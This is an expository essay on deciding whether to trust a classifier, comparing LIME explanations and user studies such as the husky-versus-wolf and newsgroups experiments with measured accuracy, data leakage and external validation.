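# Judging a model's trustworthiness from a few explanations

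## The decision to trust a classifier and the three ways to check it

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example an email to "urgent" or "routine". Before an organisation uses one, somebody has to decide whether to trust it, and that person often did not build it and could not follow its internal calculations. They can look at its measured accuracy, at raw examples with its predictions beside them, or at explanations. An explanation here shows what the model's prediction on one input depended on, for example as a short list of weighted words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely studied way of producing such lists, and noted that people have the patience to read only a few of them.

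Suppose the manager of a customer support desk has ten minutes to decide whether to use a classifier that sorts incoming email into urgent and routine. Customers with emergencies will wait if she accepts a bad classifier, and her staff will keep sorting by hand if she rejects a good one.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Ribeiro and colleagues separate trusting a prediction from trusting a model. Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it. For example, a model might predict flu, with sneezing and headache listed as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that evidence with what she knows about the patient. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably after deployment, on inputs nobody has looked at yet. The support manager needs to trust the model because she won't check each email.

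A person can have good grounds to trust some of a model's predictions without having good grounds to trust the model as a whole. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) describes a two-class model that is right only half the time overall, but more often on one recognisable group of cases. Someone who knows which group that is can reasonably trust some of its predictions, but nobody should let it run unattended.

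The same paper treats trust as a person's attitude and trustworthiness as the model's ability to do some stated job. Trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one can test this by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. If a polished interface caused the trust, it won't fall. So a display doesn't succeed just by making people trust a model more, and if the model is bad, a successful display makes them trust it less. This goal is usually called calibrated trust, which *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), following Lee and See, defines as confidence that tracks a system's actual capabilities and limitations.

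Asking people how trustworthy a model seems mostly measures how much they trust it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants rated fifteen predictions both for their own trust and for how trustworthy each prediction seemed, and the two ratings correlated at .93. To find out whether trust is warranted, a researcher needs models whose quality is known independently of anyone's opinion.

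People have to infer a system's trustworthiness from cues. According to *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a cue must be relevant to the system's real qualities, and the person must notice it and use it properly. Accuracy figures, raw examples and explanations are all cues, and each can fail to meet either condition.

### How a good accuracy figure can mislead

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. It reveals when a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not when all the collected data share a defect, because the held-out examples come from the same collection.

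This can go wrong through distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained and tested on. For example, next year's emails may concern a product that didn't exist when the supplier gathered the old ones. It can also go wrong through data leakage, which *Leakage in data mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, defines as the introduction of information about the target that should not be legitimately available to the model.

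The standard example comes from a 2008 competition on detecting breast cancer in X-ray images. Perlich, Melville and colleagues noticed that the patient's ID number predicted the disease (*Breast Cancer Identification*, 2008). Of the 254 patients with IDs below 20,000, 36% had cancer; of the 414 with IDs between 100,000 and 500,000, 1% did. The winning team guessed that the organisers had pooled data from different institutions, and the organisers later said they had combined different time periods to get more cancer cases. Either way, the pattern also held in the test data, so a model that used it would score well there but lose that advantage in a new hospital.

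Ribeiro and colleagues use this case to argue for explanations, since the patient ID would appear in the list of reasons and any doctor would object to it. That seems right, but Perlich and colleagues also found that deleting the ID would not have removed the leak. A simple model using only the image features of non-cancerous spots could identify the patients with low IDs fairly well. It ranked a spot from that group above one from outside it about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier without the ID could therefore still exploit the patient's origin through image measurements, and an explanation listing those measurements would look reasonable.

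Leakage also occurs outside competitions. *REFORMS* (2023) describes a model from the US company Epic whose inputs included whether the patient had already been prescribed antibiotics, which inflated its measured performance. Every paper in the survey of failures in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) reported some form of leakage.

The broader term is "spurious signal", which means a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no real connection with the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, created one by pasting every bird in their training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals.

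### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME is a feature attribution method, which means it scores each part of the input by its influence on the prediction. It works by sending inputs to the classifier and reading the outputs, so it doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

In an invented example, the support manager's classifier gives the four-word email "Refund late again, Priya" a 92% probability of being urgent. LIME makes many copies of the email with random words deleted (for an image, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead) and runs the classifier on each copy. It then weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so a copy missing one word counts more than a copy missing three. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives the weight as exp(−d²/2ν²), where ν is 0.25 by default and d is the cosine distance between the copy and the original. Here,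 that distance equals one minus the square root of the share of words kept.

Finally LIME fits a simple model to the results. The simple model has a constant plus one weight for each word it uses, and it may use at most K words. The fit minimises the weighted squared loss

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where x is the original email, z is an altered copy, z′ is the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros (word kept, word deleted), f is the classifier, g is the simple model and π is the closeness weight. With K set to 2, the best fit here has a constant of 0.25, a weight of 0.54 for "Priya" and a weight of 0.11 for "late".

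| Words kept | Classifier's output f | Closeness weight π | Simple model's output g |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund, late, again, Priya | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| refund, late, Priya | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| refund, again, Priya | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| refund, late, again | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| refund, again | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Priya | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The fourth row is decisive because deleting "Priya" drops the classifier's output from 0.92 to 0.37. The manager would like to see an explanation based on "refund" and "late", but that explanation might still give 0.90 for this copy. Its weighted squared error on this row alone would then be 0.87 × (0.37 − 0.90)², or about 0.24, while the fitted explanation's error is almost zero.

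The manager sees only "Priya +0.54, late +0.11", and LIME doesn't provide the background knowledge she needs to judge those weights. If she knows that Priya is a colleague who happened to forward most of last spring's angry complaints, she has found a spurious signal. If she thinks Priya is a customer with a history of emergencies, she may find the weight sensible.

The original version of LIME picks the K words with Lasso, a regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then sets their weights by least squares. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports that the default software fits the weights by ridge regression, which shrinks large ones a little. The explanation holds only near the one email, and "late" could get a quite different weight in another. Ribeiro and colleagues name two further weaknesses. If the classifier behaves in a very non-linear way even close to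 the input, no short weighted list will describe it faithfully. Some reasons also can't be found by removing parts of the input. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches won't reveal that the tint was responsible.

### The reader's limits, K and B

K, the explanation length, is the number of words or image patches shown in one explanation. This limit helps the reader, because if hundreds of features contribute to a prediction, a full list is accurate but too long to be useful. However, a small K can leave out a bad reason that ranks just below the ones shown.

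B, the budget, is the number of explanations a person is willing to read before judging the model. A task in the 2016 LIME paper gives a rough idea of its size. Crowd workers took 3.6 minutes on average to read ten explanations of ten words each and mark words to delete. At about 22 seconds per explanation, the manager could read fewer than thirty in her ten minutes if she did nothing else.

A small B matters most when the flaw is rare. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. The classifier they trained on the rest learned to treat "movie" as a sign of a positive review, and it did no better than chance on test reviews containing the word. Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained it, so someone who reads six randomly chosen explanations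 has less than a 20% chance of seeing one where the flaw could show. With fifteen explanations, the chance is about 40%. Choosing the explanations in a better way might improve those odds.

Held-out accuracy uses little of this budget because it takes only seconds to read. It draws on all the held-out examples, but it can't reveal defects they share with the training data. Raw examples with predictions use about as much of the budget as explanations do. They let the manager see whether the answers are sensible, but not whether the model reached a right answer for a bad reason. Explanations give the reason for a handful of cases. Jacovi and colleagues point out that explanations help only if the reader understands how the model reached its decision and already has some idea of what acceptable reasoning looks like. Most people would object to a model that decides by counting commas, but far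 fewer would know enough to object to one that misuses a measurement in an X-ray.

### Four ways to measure success

To test whether a check works, researchers usually plant a flaw in a model and see what people do. The tasks they give people vary, and the results are not always consistent.

One option is to show people two classifiers and ask which will do better in the real world. This is easy to score, but a correct choice only identifies the better one, and both may be unfit for use. In the 2016 LIME experiment of this type, the better classifier still misclassified 31% of web pages from outside its dataset.

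Rating a single model for deployment is closer to what the support manager has to do. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers and to say, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend the model for sale. Each rating depends on what the participant noticed and how bad they think it is.

A third measure is whether people can name the flaw in their own words, which independent judges then compare with the planted one.

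The simulation test asks people to predict the model's outputs on new inputs rather than give their approval. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran it in two forms. In forward simulation, people study examples and then predict the model's outputs on others. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and predict the output for an edited version of that input. Hase and Bansal chose test inputs on which the model was right half the time, so nobody could succeed by just giving the true label. These tests are expensive to run with people, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes, and some researchers now use language models instead.

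These measures test different abilities, and a person can have one without the others. For example, someone may notice a flaw without rejecting the model for it. When shown explanations of the classifier that Adebayo and colleagues had trained on sky and bamboo, most participants said that the highlighted regions were not where they expected, but they weren't sure that this mattered. Their median ratings of it were still 2, 2 and 3 for the three explanation methods, against 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and some recommended it for sale.

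People can also predict a model's output without being able to describe its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify wiggly curves, with highlights meant to mark the decisive stretch of each curve. Among those whose highlights were fully correct, 23 predicted at least 80% of the test cases correctly. Only 12 of the 23 named the rule, which was whether the stretch held a peak or a valley. Nine named a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Scoring only the descriptions would have failed nearly half of the best predictors, though some of them may have learned the rule and been unable to put it into words, since an abstract curve is hard to describe.

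*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people on a model that estimates apartment prices (a number, so not a classifier). Everyone saw the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. People who saw a simple formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's output. But in the first experiment, people who could see the model's workings were less likely to correct its large mistakes on odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The likely cause is information overload, because the difference mostly vanished when the researchers added a note that the apartments were unusual. Being able to predict the model's output did not prevent overreliance here, meaning the acceptance of wrong outputs.

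People's own ratings may not show whether an explanation helped them, although asking for ratings is simpler than testing. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. In Baer and colleagues' study, 37% of the people shown the least correct highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but their group predicted its decisions correctly only 52.5% of the time, about as well as guessing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes a parallel point, that how much people say they trust a system doesn't show whether they can tell its good advice from its bad. For the support manager's decision, the most useful evidence is probably what people do with models already known to be good or bad: which one they choose, and whether they would let it run.

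## The case for reading a few explanations

The support manager knows things about her desk that the supplier's accuracy figure leaves out, such as who Priya is and which complaints tend to become emergencies. Ribeiro and colleagues base their case for explanations on this kind of knowledge. They argue that people who would use a classifier usually know something about its subject, and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they see the reason for it.

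### The argument

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that held-out examples can share defects with the training data, and that what a developer can measure may not be what the organisation wants. Cleaner data would not fix the second problem. The owners of a website that recommends articles can measure whether its model predicts clicks, but they may care more about whether readers keep coming back. They might then prefer a less accurate model that gives little weight to clickbait, and to make that choice they have to know what each model relies on.

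The main example in "Why Should I Trust You?" uses 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups that many researchers have used to compare classifiers. A classifier trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94% of the held-out posts right. But LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts are about atheism.

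Held-out accuracy could not have exposed this. In O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, the same three researchers also count the word in the test posts. It occurs in almost 20% of them, and only two of those are about Christianity, so using the header also raises a classifier's test accuracy. The classifier in that article, a different type made of 500 decision trees that vote, scored 92.4%. The prediction they chose to explain was correct, so someone who looked only at the classifier's mistakes would have skipped it. Deleting the headers doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier then uses the names of frequent posters.

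One explained post isn't enough to judge a whole classifier, so Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing several. They choose the posts with submodular pick, a greedy procedure that covers as many important features as possible with little repetition. If the reasons look sensible across a representative handful, the reader has some grounds to trust the model, but if header words keep appearing among them, she has grounds to reject it.

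They describe explained examples as complementary to summary statistics such as accuracy. In the O'Reilly article they call explanations "an additional useful tool", because people have intuitions and business knowledge that metrics rarely capture. The manager should still ask for the accuracy figure, because a classifier can give sensible reasons and miss half the emergencies.

This works only if LIME lists the reasons the classifier actually used and the reader recognises a bad reason when she sees one. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the first condition mainly with simulated readers, and the second in three experiments with people.

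### Simulated readers

To compare LIME's lists with a known answer, the researchers trained two classifiers simple enough to read directly. The classifiers were trained on reviews of books and DVDs, and no prediction depended on more than ten words. LIME's ten-word lists contained over 90% of the words the classifiers used. That is a good result, but people have the least need for LIME when models are this simple. The measure also reflects only the words LIME missed, not any irrelevant words it added.

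The next simulation tested trust in single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting those words from the review changed it. The simulated reader had to judge whether each prediction was trustworthy from its explanation alone. They scored these judgments with F1, which reaches 100 only if the reader trusts every trustworthy prediction and no others.

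| Source of the explanation | F1 across eight combinations of classifier and dataset |
|---|---|
| LIME | 91.8 to 96.7 |
| Parzen (approximates the whole classifier at once) | 81.7 to 94.3 |
| Deletion (removes the most influential words until the prediction changes) | 45.0 to 58.1 |
| Ten random words | 14.2 to 14.8 |

The bottom two rows look worse than they should because the researchers made readers of those lists follow a harsher rule, rejecting a prediction if any untrustworthy word appeared in the list. When a quarter of all words are untrustworthy, ten random words include at least one about 94% of the time, so readers given random words rejected nearly every prediction. The comparison with Parzen is fairer, and LIME leads it by about 2 to 13 points.

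A third simulation comes closest to the manager's problem, because it varied the budget B. The researchers added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data (validation data are held-out examples used for comparing models), each feature occurred in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so a classifier could use it to predict the class. In the final test data, each occurred in 10% of the reviews of both classes, so it no longer helped. The researchers then repeatedly trained pairs of random forests, each a set of 30 decision trees that vote, until the two forests had validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other and test accuracies at least 5% apart. Validation accuracy therefore couldn't be used to pick the better forest.

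The simulated reader looked at B explanations for each forest and marked every artificial feature that appeared in them. It then counted the validation predictions it should distrust because of those features, and chose the forest with fewer. Across 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick found the better forest more often than any other combination. Its lead over LIME with randomly chosen reviews was large when the reader saw only a few explanations.

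Unlike the manager, this simulated reader recognises every artificial feature the first time one appears and never marks a good feature by mistake. It also calculates what the marked features do across all 320 reviews in the validation set, whereas a manager who spots "Priya" in one email has to guess how many other emails the name affects. She could partly check her guess with a tool like the demonstration Ribeiro and colleagues built, in which users can type their own text and see it explained. She could swap Priya's name for someone else's and see what changes.

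The researchers would probably reply that they wanted a perfect reader. If the reader never errs, a wrong choice must come from the explanations or from how they were selected, and the researchers can compare methods at many values of B without recruiting thousands of people. I think that works for comparing methods, but it makes the success rates closer to an upper limit on how well people will do than to a prediction.

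### Choosing between two newsgroups classifiers

The first experiment with people used the newsgroups classifier and a second classifier. To make the second, the researchers manually removed many of the features that don't generalise and trained the same kind of classifier on the rest. To test both outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on 1,638 new web pages |
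|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so very little of what the original classifier had learned carried over to them. Someone choosing by held-out accuracy would still pick it.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They knew the basics about religion and weren't machine learning experts. Each saw the text of six documents (B = 6), with a six-word explanation (K = 6) from each classifier side by side, and then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The researchers compared two ways of explaining predictions (LIME and the deletion method) and two ways of choosing documents (submodular pick and random choice), giving four conditions with 100 people in each. They also randomised the order of the documents and the position of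 the classifiers.

Ribeiro and colleagues found that 89% of people chose the better classifier when they saw LIME explanations for documents selected by submodular pick, compared with 68% for a baseline and the 50% expected from guessing. LIME beat the deletion method however the researchers chose the documents, and submodular pick beat random choice with both kinds of explanation. With 100 people, the standard error on the 89% is about 3 points, so luck in recruiting can't explain the result. After reading about six documents, people with no technical training picked the model they would have rejected if they had gone by accuracy.

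It's harder to say how much of this the explanations contributed, because no group saw only the text and the predictions. The experiment shows that some explanations work better than others, but not how well people would have done without any. They would probably have done much worse than 89%, though the size of the gap is a guess. On held-out posts, the original classifier makes fewer mistakes than the cleaned one (about 0.4 in every six posts, against 0.7), so the predictions alone would slightly favour the wrong choice. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Groce and others, whose participants looked at many mistakes on the newsgroups data and never noticed its serious problems.

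The participants also knew they were choosing between two models, so they only had to decide which set of words looked worse. A list containing "Host" looks odd next to a list without it. The support manager has one classifier and no other model to compare it with. The researchers could correctly answer that developers often choose between several candidates, but that doesn't settle the manager's case.

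Another limit is that all 400 people judged the same pair of classifiers. The standard error therefore estimates how much the result would vary with different people, not with different models. The simulation covered many pairs, but only with a reader who never makes mistakes.

This pair also had an unusually visible flaw. If "Posting" occurs in 22% of posts, six randomly chosen posts will include at least one with the word about 77% of the time, and other header words raise the odds further. For the film-review classifier misled by the word "movie", the equivalent figure was under 20%. Idahl and colleagues complain that most tests of explanations ignore the chance of missing the flaw, because every example contains it or because the experimenters show only examples that do. They exempt submodular pick because it is at least designed to find the right examples without knowing the flaw in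 advance.

### Removing bad words

In the second experiment, people read ten explanations of only the original newsgroups classifier and marked words that it should not use. Ten people did this first, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five more people then did the same for each of the ten new classifiers, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. At 3.6 minutes a round, the reading and marking behind each final classifier took just under eleven minutes.

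Average accuracy on the web pages rose from 57% to 74%. The participants didn't know that the web pages existed, so they can't have tailored their choices to them. The result is also better than the 69.0% the researchers had reached with their own clean-up. In *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, Singh similarly compares the lay participants' results with those of a classifier that the researchers had cleaned without explanations. Submodular pick again did better than random choice, and it led people to remove an average of 200 words rather than 157.

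Three rounds of ten explanations with ten words each can show at most 300 different words, so the participants, who deleted 200, removed at least two thirds of what they saw. They may have been right to, since this classifier relied on many bad words. But the researchers didn't test automatically deleting every displayed word, or a random two thirds of them. Without that comparison, one can't tell how much of the improvement came from people's judgement and how much from LIME showing them the classifier's influential words, which were mostly bad.

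Ribeiro and colleagues point to agreement between participants as a sign of good judgement. Of the 200 words, at least half of the users selected 174 for deletion, and all of them selected 68. But people who delete most of what they read would agree to some extent anyway. Their better argument is that accuracy on the web pages rose by 17 points, when it should have fallen if people had deleted useful religious words as readily as header words.

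So the experiment gives good evidence that untrained people can help repair a bad classifier quickly, but it is less relevant to deciding whether to trust one. The instructions already implied that some words were bad, and nobody had to judge whether the classifier was fit for use, either before the repair or afterward, when it still got about one page in four wrong. The manager probably can't retrain her supplier's classifier, although she could send the supplier a list of words that worry her.

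### Huskies and wolves

The third experiment did ask people whether they trusted a single model. The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

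Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky on snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, which left the influential patches visible and greyed out the rest, and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators decided by majority whether each student's answers mentioned snow or the background.

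| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row probably understates the change, because the students who mentioned snow the first time had all offered other guesses too, and they were much more certain after seeing the explanations. Most students who spotted the flaw rejected the model, but not all. Only two students didn't mention snow at the end, while three still trusted the classifier, so at least one student trusted it despite mentioning snow.

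The design's weakness is that the same people looked at the same photographs twice. Some of them might have worked out the snow rule on a second look without help, particularly as comparing the two mistakes reveals it. Being asked the same question again is also a hint that the first answer wasn't good enough. A control group that saw the plain photographs twice would have settled this, but the study didn't include one.

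The explanations probably contributed something. After seeing them, 13 more students mentioned snow, which seems a lot to attribute to a second look, since all 27 had just studied the pictures and written down their best theories. A greyed-out photograph with only the snow left visible also plainly conveys the answer. But the table doesn't show how much of the change came from the explanations and how much from looking again. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small; a later husky study recruited 242 people.

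The snow was also an easy flaw to show. Every photograph either had snow or lacked it, so any ten would have shown it. The choice of examples matters much more when a flaw is rare. Idahl and colleagues argue that a planted flaw should be hard to spot in the raw data, since otherwise nobody needs an explanation to find it. By that standard the husky task is only a moderately good test, because 12 of the 27 students suspected the snow before they saw any explanations. The researchers also knew there was a flaw to find, because they had planted it.

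The students never judged a sound classifier, which is a more serious gap for the manager. Trust would also have fallen in this experiment if explanations made people suspicious of every model. Nearly all the students named the real flaw, which suggests that their distrust was not just general suspicion. Still, none of the three human experiments measured how often explanations lead people to reject a trustworthy model, a mistake that would leave the manager's staff sorting email by hand.

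Ribeiro and colleagues think explanations can reassure. When Google's Inception network, an image classifier, labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard, which the two instruments share. They take this as a reason to trust the network more, because the mistake was understandable. However, they relied on a single photograph and didn't test the effect on participants.

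## The case for relying on measured accuracy

The support manager could skip the explanations and ask how often the classifier is right. Some researchers in medicine think accuracy is the better basis for trust, if it is well tested. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods probably won't deliver the trust, transparency and protection from bias that people hope for in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct route to those goals, which means testing a model both on data from the same source as its training data and on data from elsewhere. They also caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

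### Why performance might be enough

The manager wants emergencies to get quick answers. Explanations give her only indirect evidence about that, because she has to judge which reasons are good. A count of the model's right and wrong answers on all the test examples is much closer to what she cares about. Statisticians can also estimate how much chance may have affected the count, which is much harder to do for an impression formed from ten explanations. The count also doesn't depend on whether the model's reasons look convincing.

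In the debate about medical AI, *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this position reliabilism. It is roughly the view that a doctor can be justified in relying on a process with a good record even if she can't follow how it works.

Doctors already rely on measured results when they prescribe drugs. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have also harmed patients by trusting a plausible explanation over a test. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that it didn't. *OASIS +*, which presents a model for predicting deaths in hospital, proposes holding such models to the same standard as medications. Researchers would randomly decide which patients' doctors see the model's results, and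 hospitals would adopt the model if those patients did better.

The comparison with drugs supports testing, but not trusting whatever accuracy figure a supplier provides. A good drug trial recruits patients similar to those who will take the drug, whereas the supplier may have tested the classifier on emails quite unlike the manager's.

A more recent restatement, *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025), disputes the assumption on which the case for explanations depends, that readers can check a model's reasons against what they know. It argues that people find it hard not to read an explanation as a claim about causes. They may then accept a model because its reasons match their beliefs, or wrongly dismiss one because its reasons conflict with them. For example, the manager might reject a classifier for treating "thanks" as a sign of urgency,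 even though customers with emergencies may be the ones who write "thanks in advance". The article argues for basing trust on validation and on impact studies, which measure whether a model improves the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts should certify a system's performance instead of trying to explain its outputs afterwards. It distinguishes trust, which is psychological confidence, from reliance, which is practical dependence based on consistent and checkable results. It also argues that a simplified explanation can't be completely faithful, since a completely faithful one would amount to the model itself. That is true of LIME, but LIME can still be useful, because a list of most of the words a classifier depends on can reveal that the classifier is bad.

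The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ghassemi and colleagues are writing about decisions for single patients, while the manager is deciding about a whole model. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, explanations can and should help people audit models for flaws and biases. The manager's decision is much more like an audit than a decision about one patient's care. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the arguments against unexplainable systems compelling when the systems act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general. The manager's classifier would act autonomously, though on emails rather than patients.

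Another objection is that a more accurate model may do less good. Some writers have said that insisting on interpretable models could be a "lethal prejudice", because patients suffer from errors that a more accurate model would have avoided. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that preferring accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice, since the benefit depends on how doctors and patients interpret the output. This may be right, but it is mostly a claim about results, so an impact study could settle it for a given model by comparing what doctors achieve with the black-box and interpretable versions. Defenders of testing ask for this kind of evidence.

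### How many labelled examples it takes

Suppose the two newsgroups classifiers from the LIME experiment have true accuracies on web pages of 57.3% (the original) and 69.0% (the cleaned one), and somebody wants to establish that they differ. The usual standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. If the classifiers were equally accurate, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, and if they differ this much, it detects the difference 80% of the time. With separate samples, the number of labelled examples per classifier is

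$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.573\times 0.427+0.690\times 0.310\bigr]}{(0.690-0.573)^2}\approx 263$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The term in brackets reflects how much the two scores vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the squared difference in accuracy, it takes about four times as many examples to tell two classifiers apart when that difference is halved.

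Testing the two classifiers on separate samples would require 526 labels. Scoring both on the same examples requires fewer, because each label is used twice. Only the examples that exactly one classifier gets right help show which is more accurate, and if these make up a quarter of the total, about 140 labelled examples are enough.

Someone who only has to choose between two classifiers needs even fewer examples. The table's figures apply if she scores each classifier on a separate random sample, picks the one with the higher score, and tosses a coin if they tie.

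| Labelled examples per classifier | Chance of picking the better classifier, using web pages | Chance of picking the better classifier, using held-out newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66% | 39% |
| 50 | 89% | 17% |
| 263 | over 99% | about 1% |

With about 50 labelled web pages per classifier, she would match the 89% success rate of the people who read LIME explanations. Those participants needed no labelled pages, which shows why people want explanations, although the flaw in that experiment was unusually easy to see.

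When test examples come from the wrong distribution, a larger sample can make the wrong choice more certain. This happens with the newsgroup posts, because the original classifier is better on them. A million held-out posts would shrink the margin of error on its 94.0% to about 0.05 points, but the classifier would still do badly on web pages. The margin of error accounts for chance in which posts are drawn from a collection, but not for the possibility that the whole collection is the wrong one to test on.

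Even on the right data, overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. If 5% of the manager's emails are urgent, a classifier that labels everything "routine" is 95% accurate but misses every urgent one. She should therefore ask what share of the urgent emails it catches. Only urgent emails count toward that figure, and a sample of 526 emails would contain about 26 of them. If the classifier caught 21 of the 26, or 81%, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

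Rare flaws are hard to see in an average too. If the film-review classifier misled by the word "movie" were right 90% of the time on all other reviews, its overall accuracy would be about 89%, which wouldn't alarm anyone. That figure includes the errors caused by "movie" but doesn't show which reviews they come from. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, ask developers to report results for each clinically relevant subgroup. That works well for subgroups people already worry about, such as patients underrepresented in the training data. Few people would think to check reviews that contain "movie" unless something, perhaps an explanation, had made them suspicious.

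### Testing on data from a new place or time

Because held-out data can mislead, defenders of measured accuracy recommend external validation, which means testing the unchanged model on labelled examples from another site or a later period. Kourounis and colleagues recommend collaboration between several centres because a model can perform well where it was developed and fail elsewhere.

Importantly, this test does not require anyone to guess the flaw in advance or recognise it. Even with the patient IDs deleted, the leak in the breast cancer competition would probably have shown up as a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, although the test would not have identified the cause.

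The test only helps if somebody runs it before relying on the model. *Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 defence of reasoning from mechanisms in medicine, discusses models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals have deployed such systems widely, yet external validation studies found that their performance had degraded. That is a good argument for outside testing, but the article concludes instead that accuracy isn't enough for a doctor who hears that a patient has a 73% risk of sepsis but looks stable. To decide whether to act, the doctor needs to know if the model has picked up an early sign of illness or a quirk of its training data. This is a good argument for explaining single predictions to someone who will act on them one at a time. It is weaker for the manager, who won't be looking at each email.

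The case is harder when the new site shares the defect. One neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthma patients did die less often, because hospitals typically sent them straight to intensive care. Another hospital with the same practice would find the model accurate. But if that hospital used the predictions to decide who could do without intensive care, it would deny asthma patients the treatment that had been saving them. A doctor who saw asthma listed as a reason for low risk would probably object at once.

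Defenders can reply that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision it hadn't been tested for. This seems right, and it is why they want tests tied to a specific use. Somebody still has to notice that the use has changed, and an explanation is one way to do that. A trial that measured patients' outcomes would also reveal the problem, but only after some of them had gone without care.

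Accuracy can also be hard to measure. Kourounis and colleagues say that prospective studies, which follow new cases as they arise, are resource-intensive, and that strict data-sharing rules can confine data to single centres and limit validation. For some models, such as those that predict whether a transplanted kidney will survive, it takes years to learn the true outcome.

Labels can be cheap if ordinary people know the right answer. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, paid crowd workers five cents, plus a bonus for correct answers, to judge whether a hotel review was genuine or fake. At five cents each, three judgements on each of 526 documents would cost about $79. But these workers were right only 51.1% of the time without help, so their answers would have been too inaccurate to use as labels. Lai and Tan knew which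 reviews were fake only because other researchers had commissioned them.

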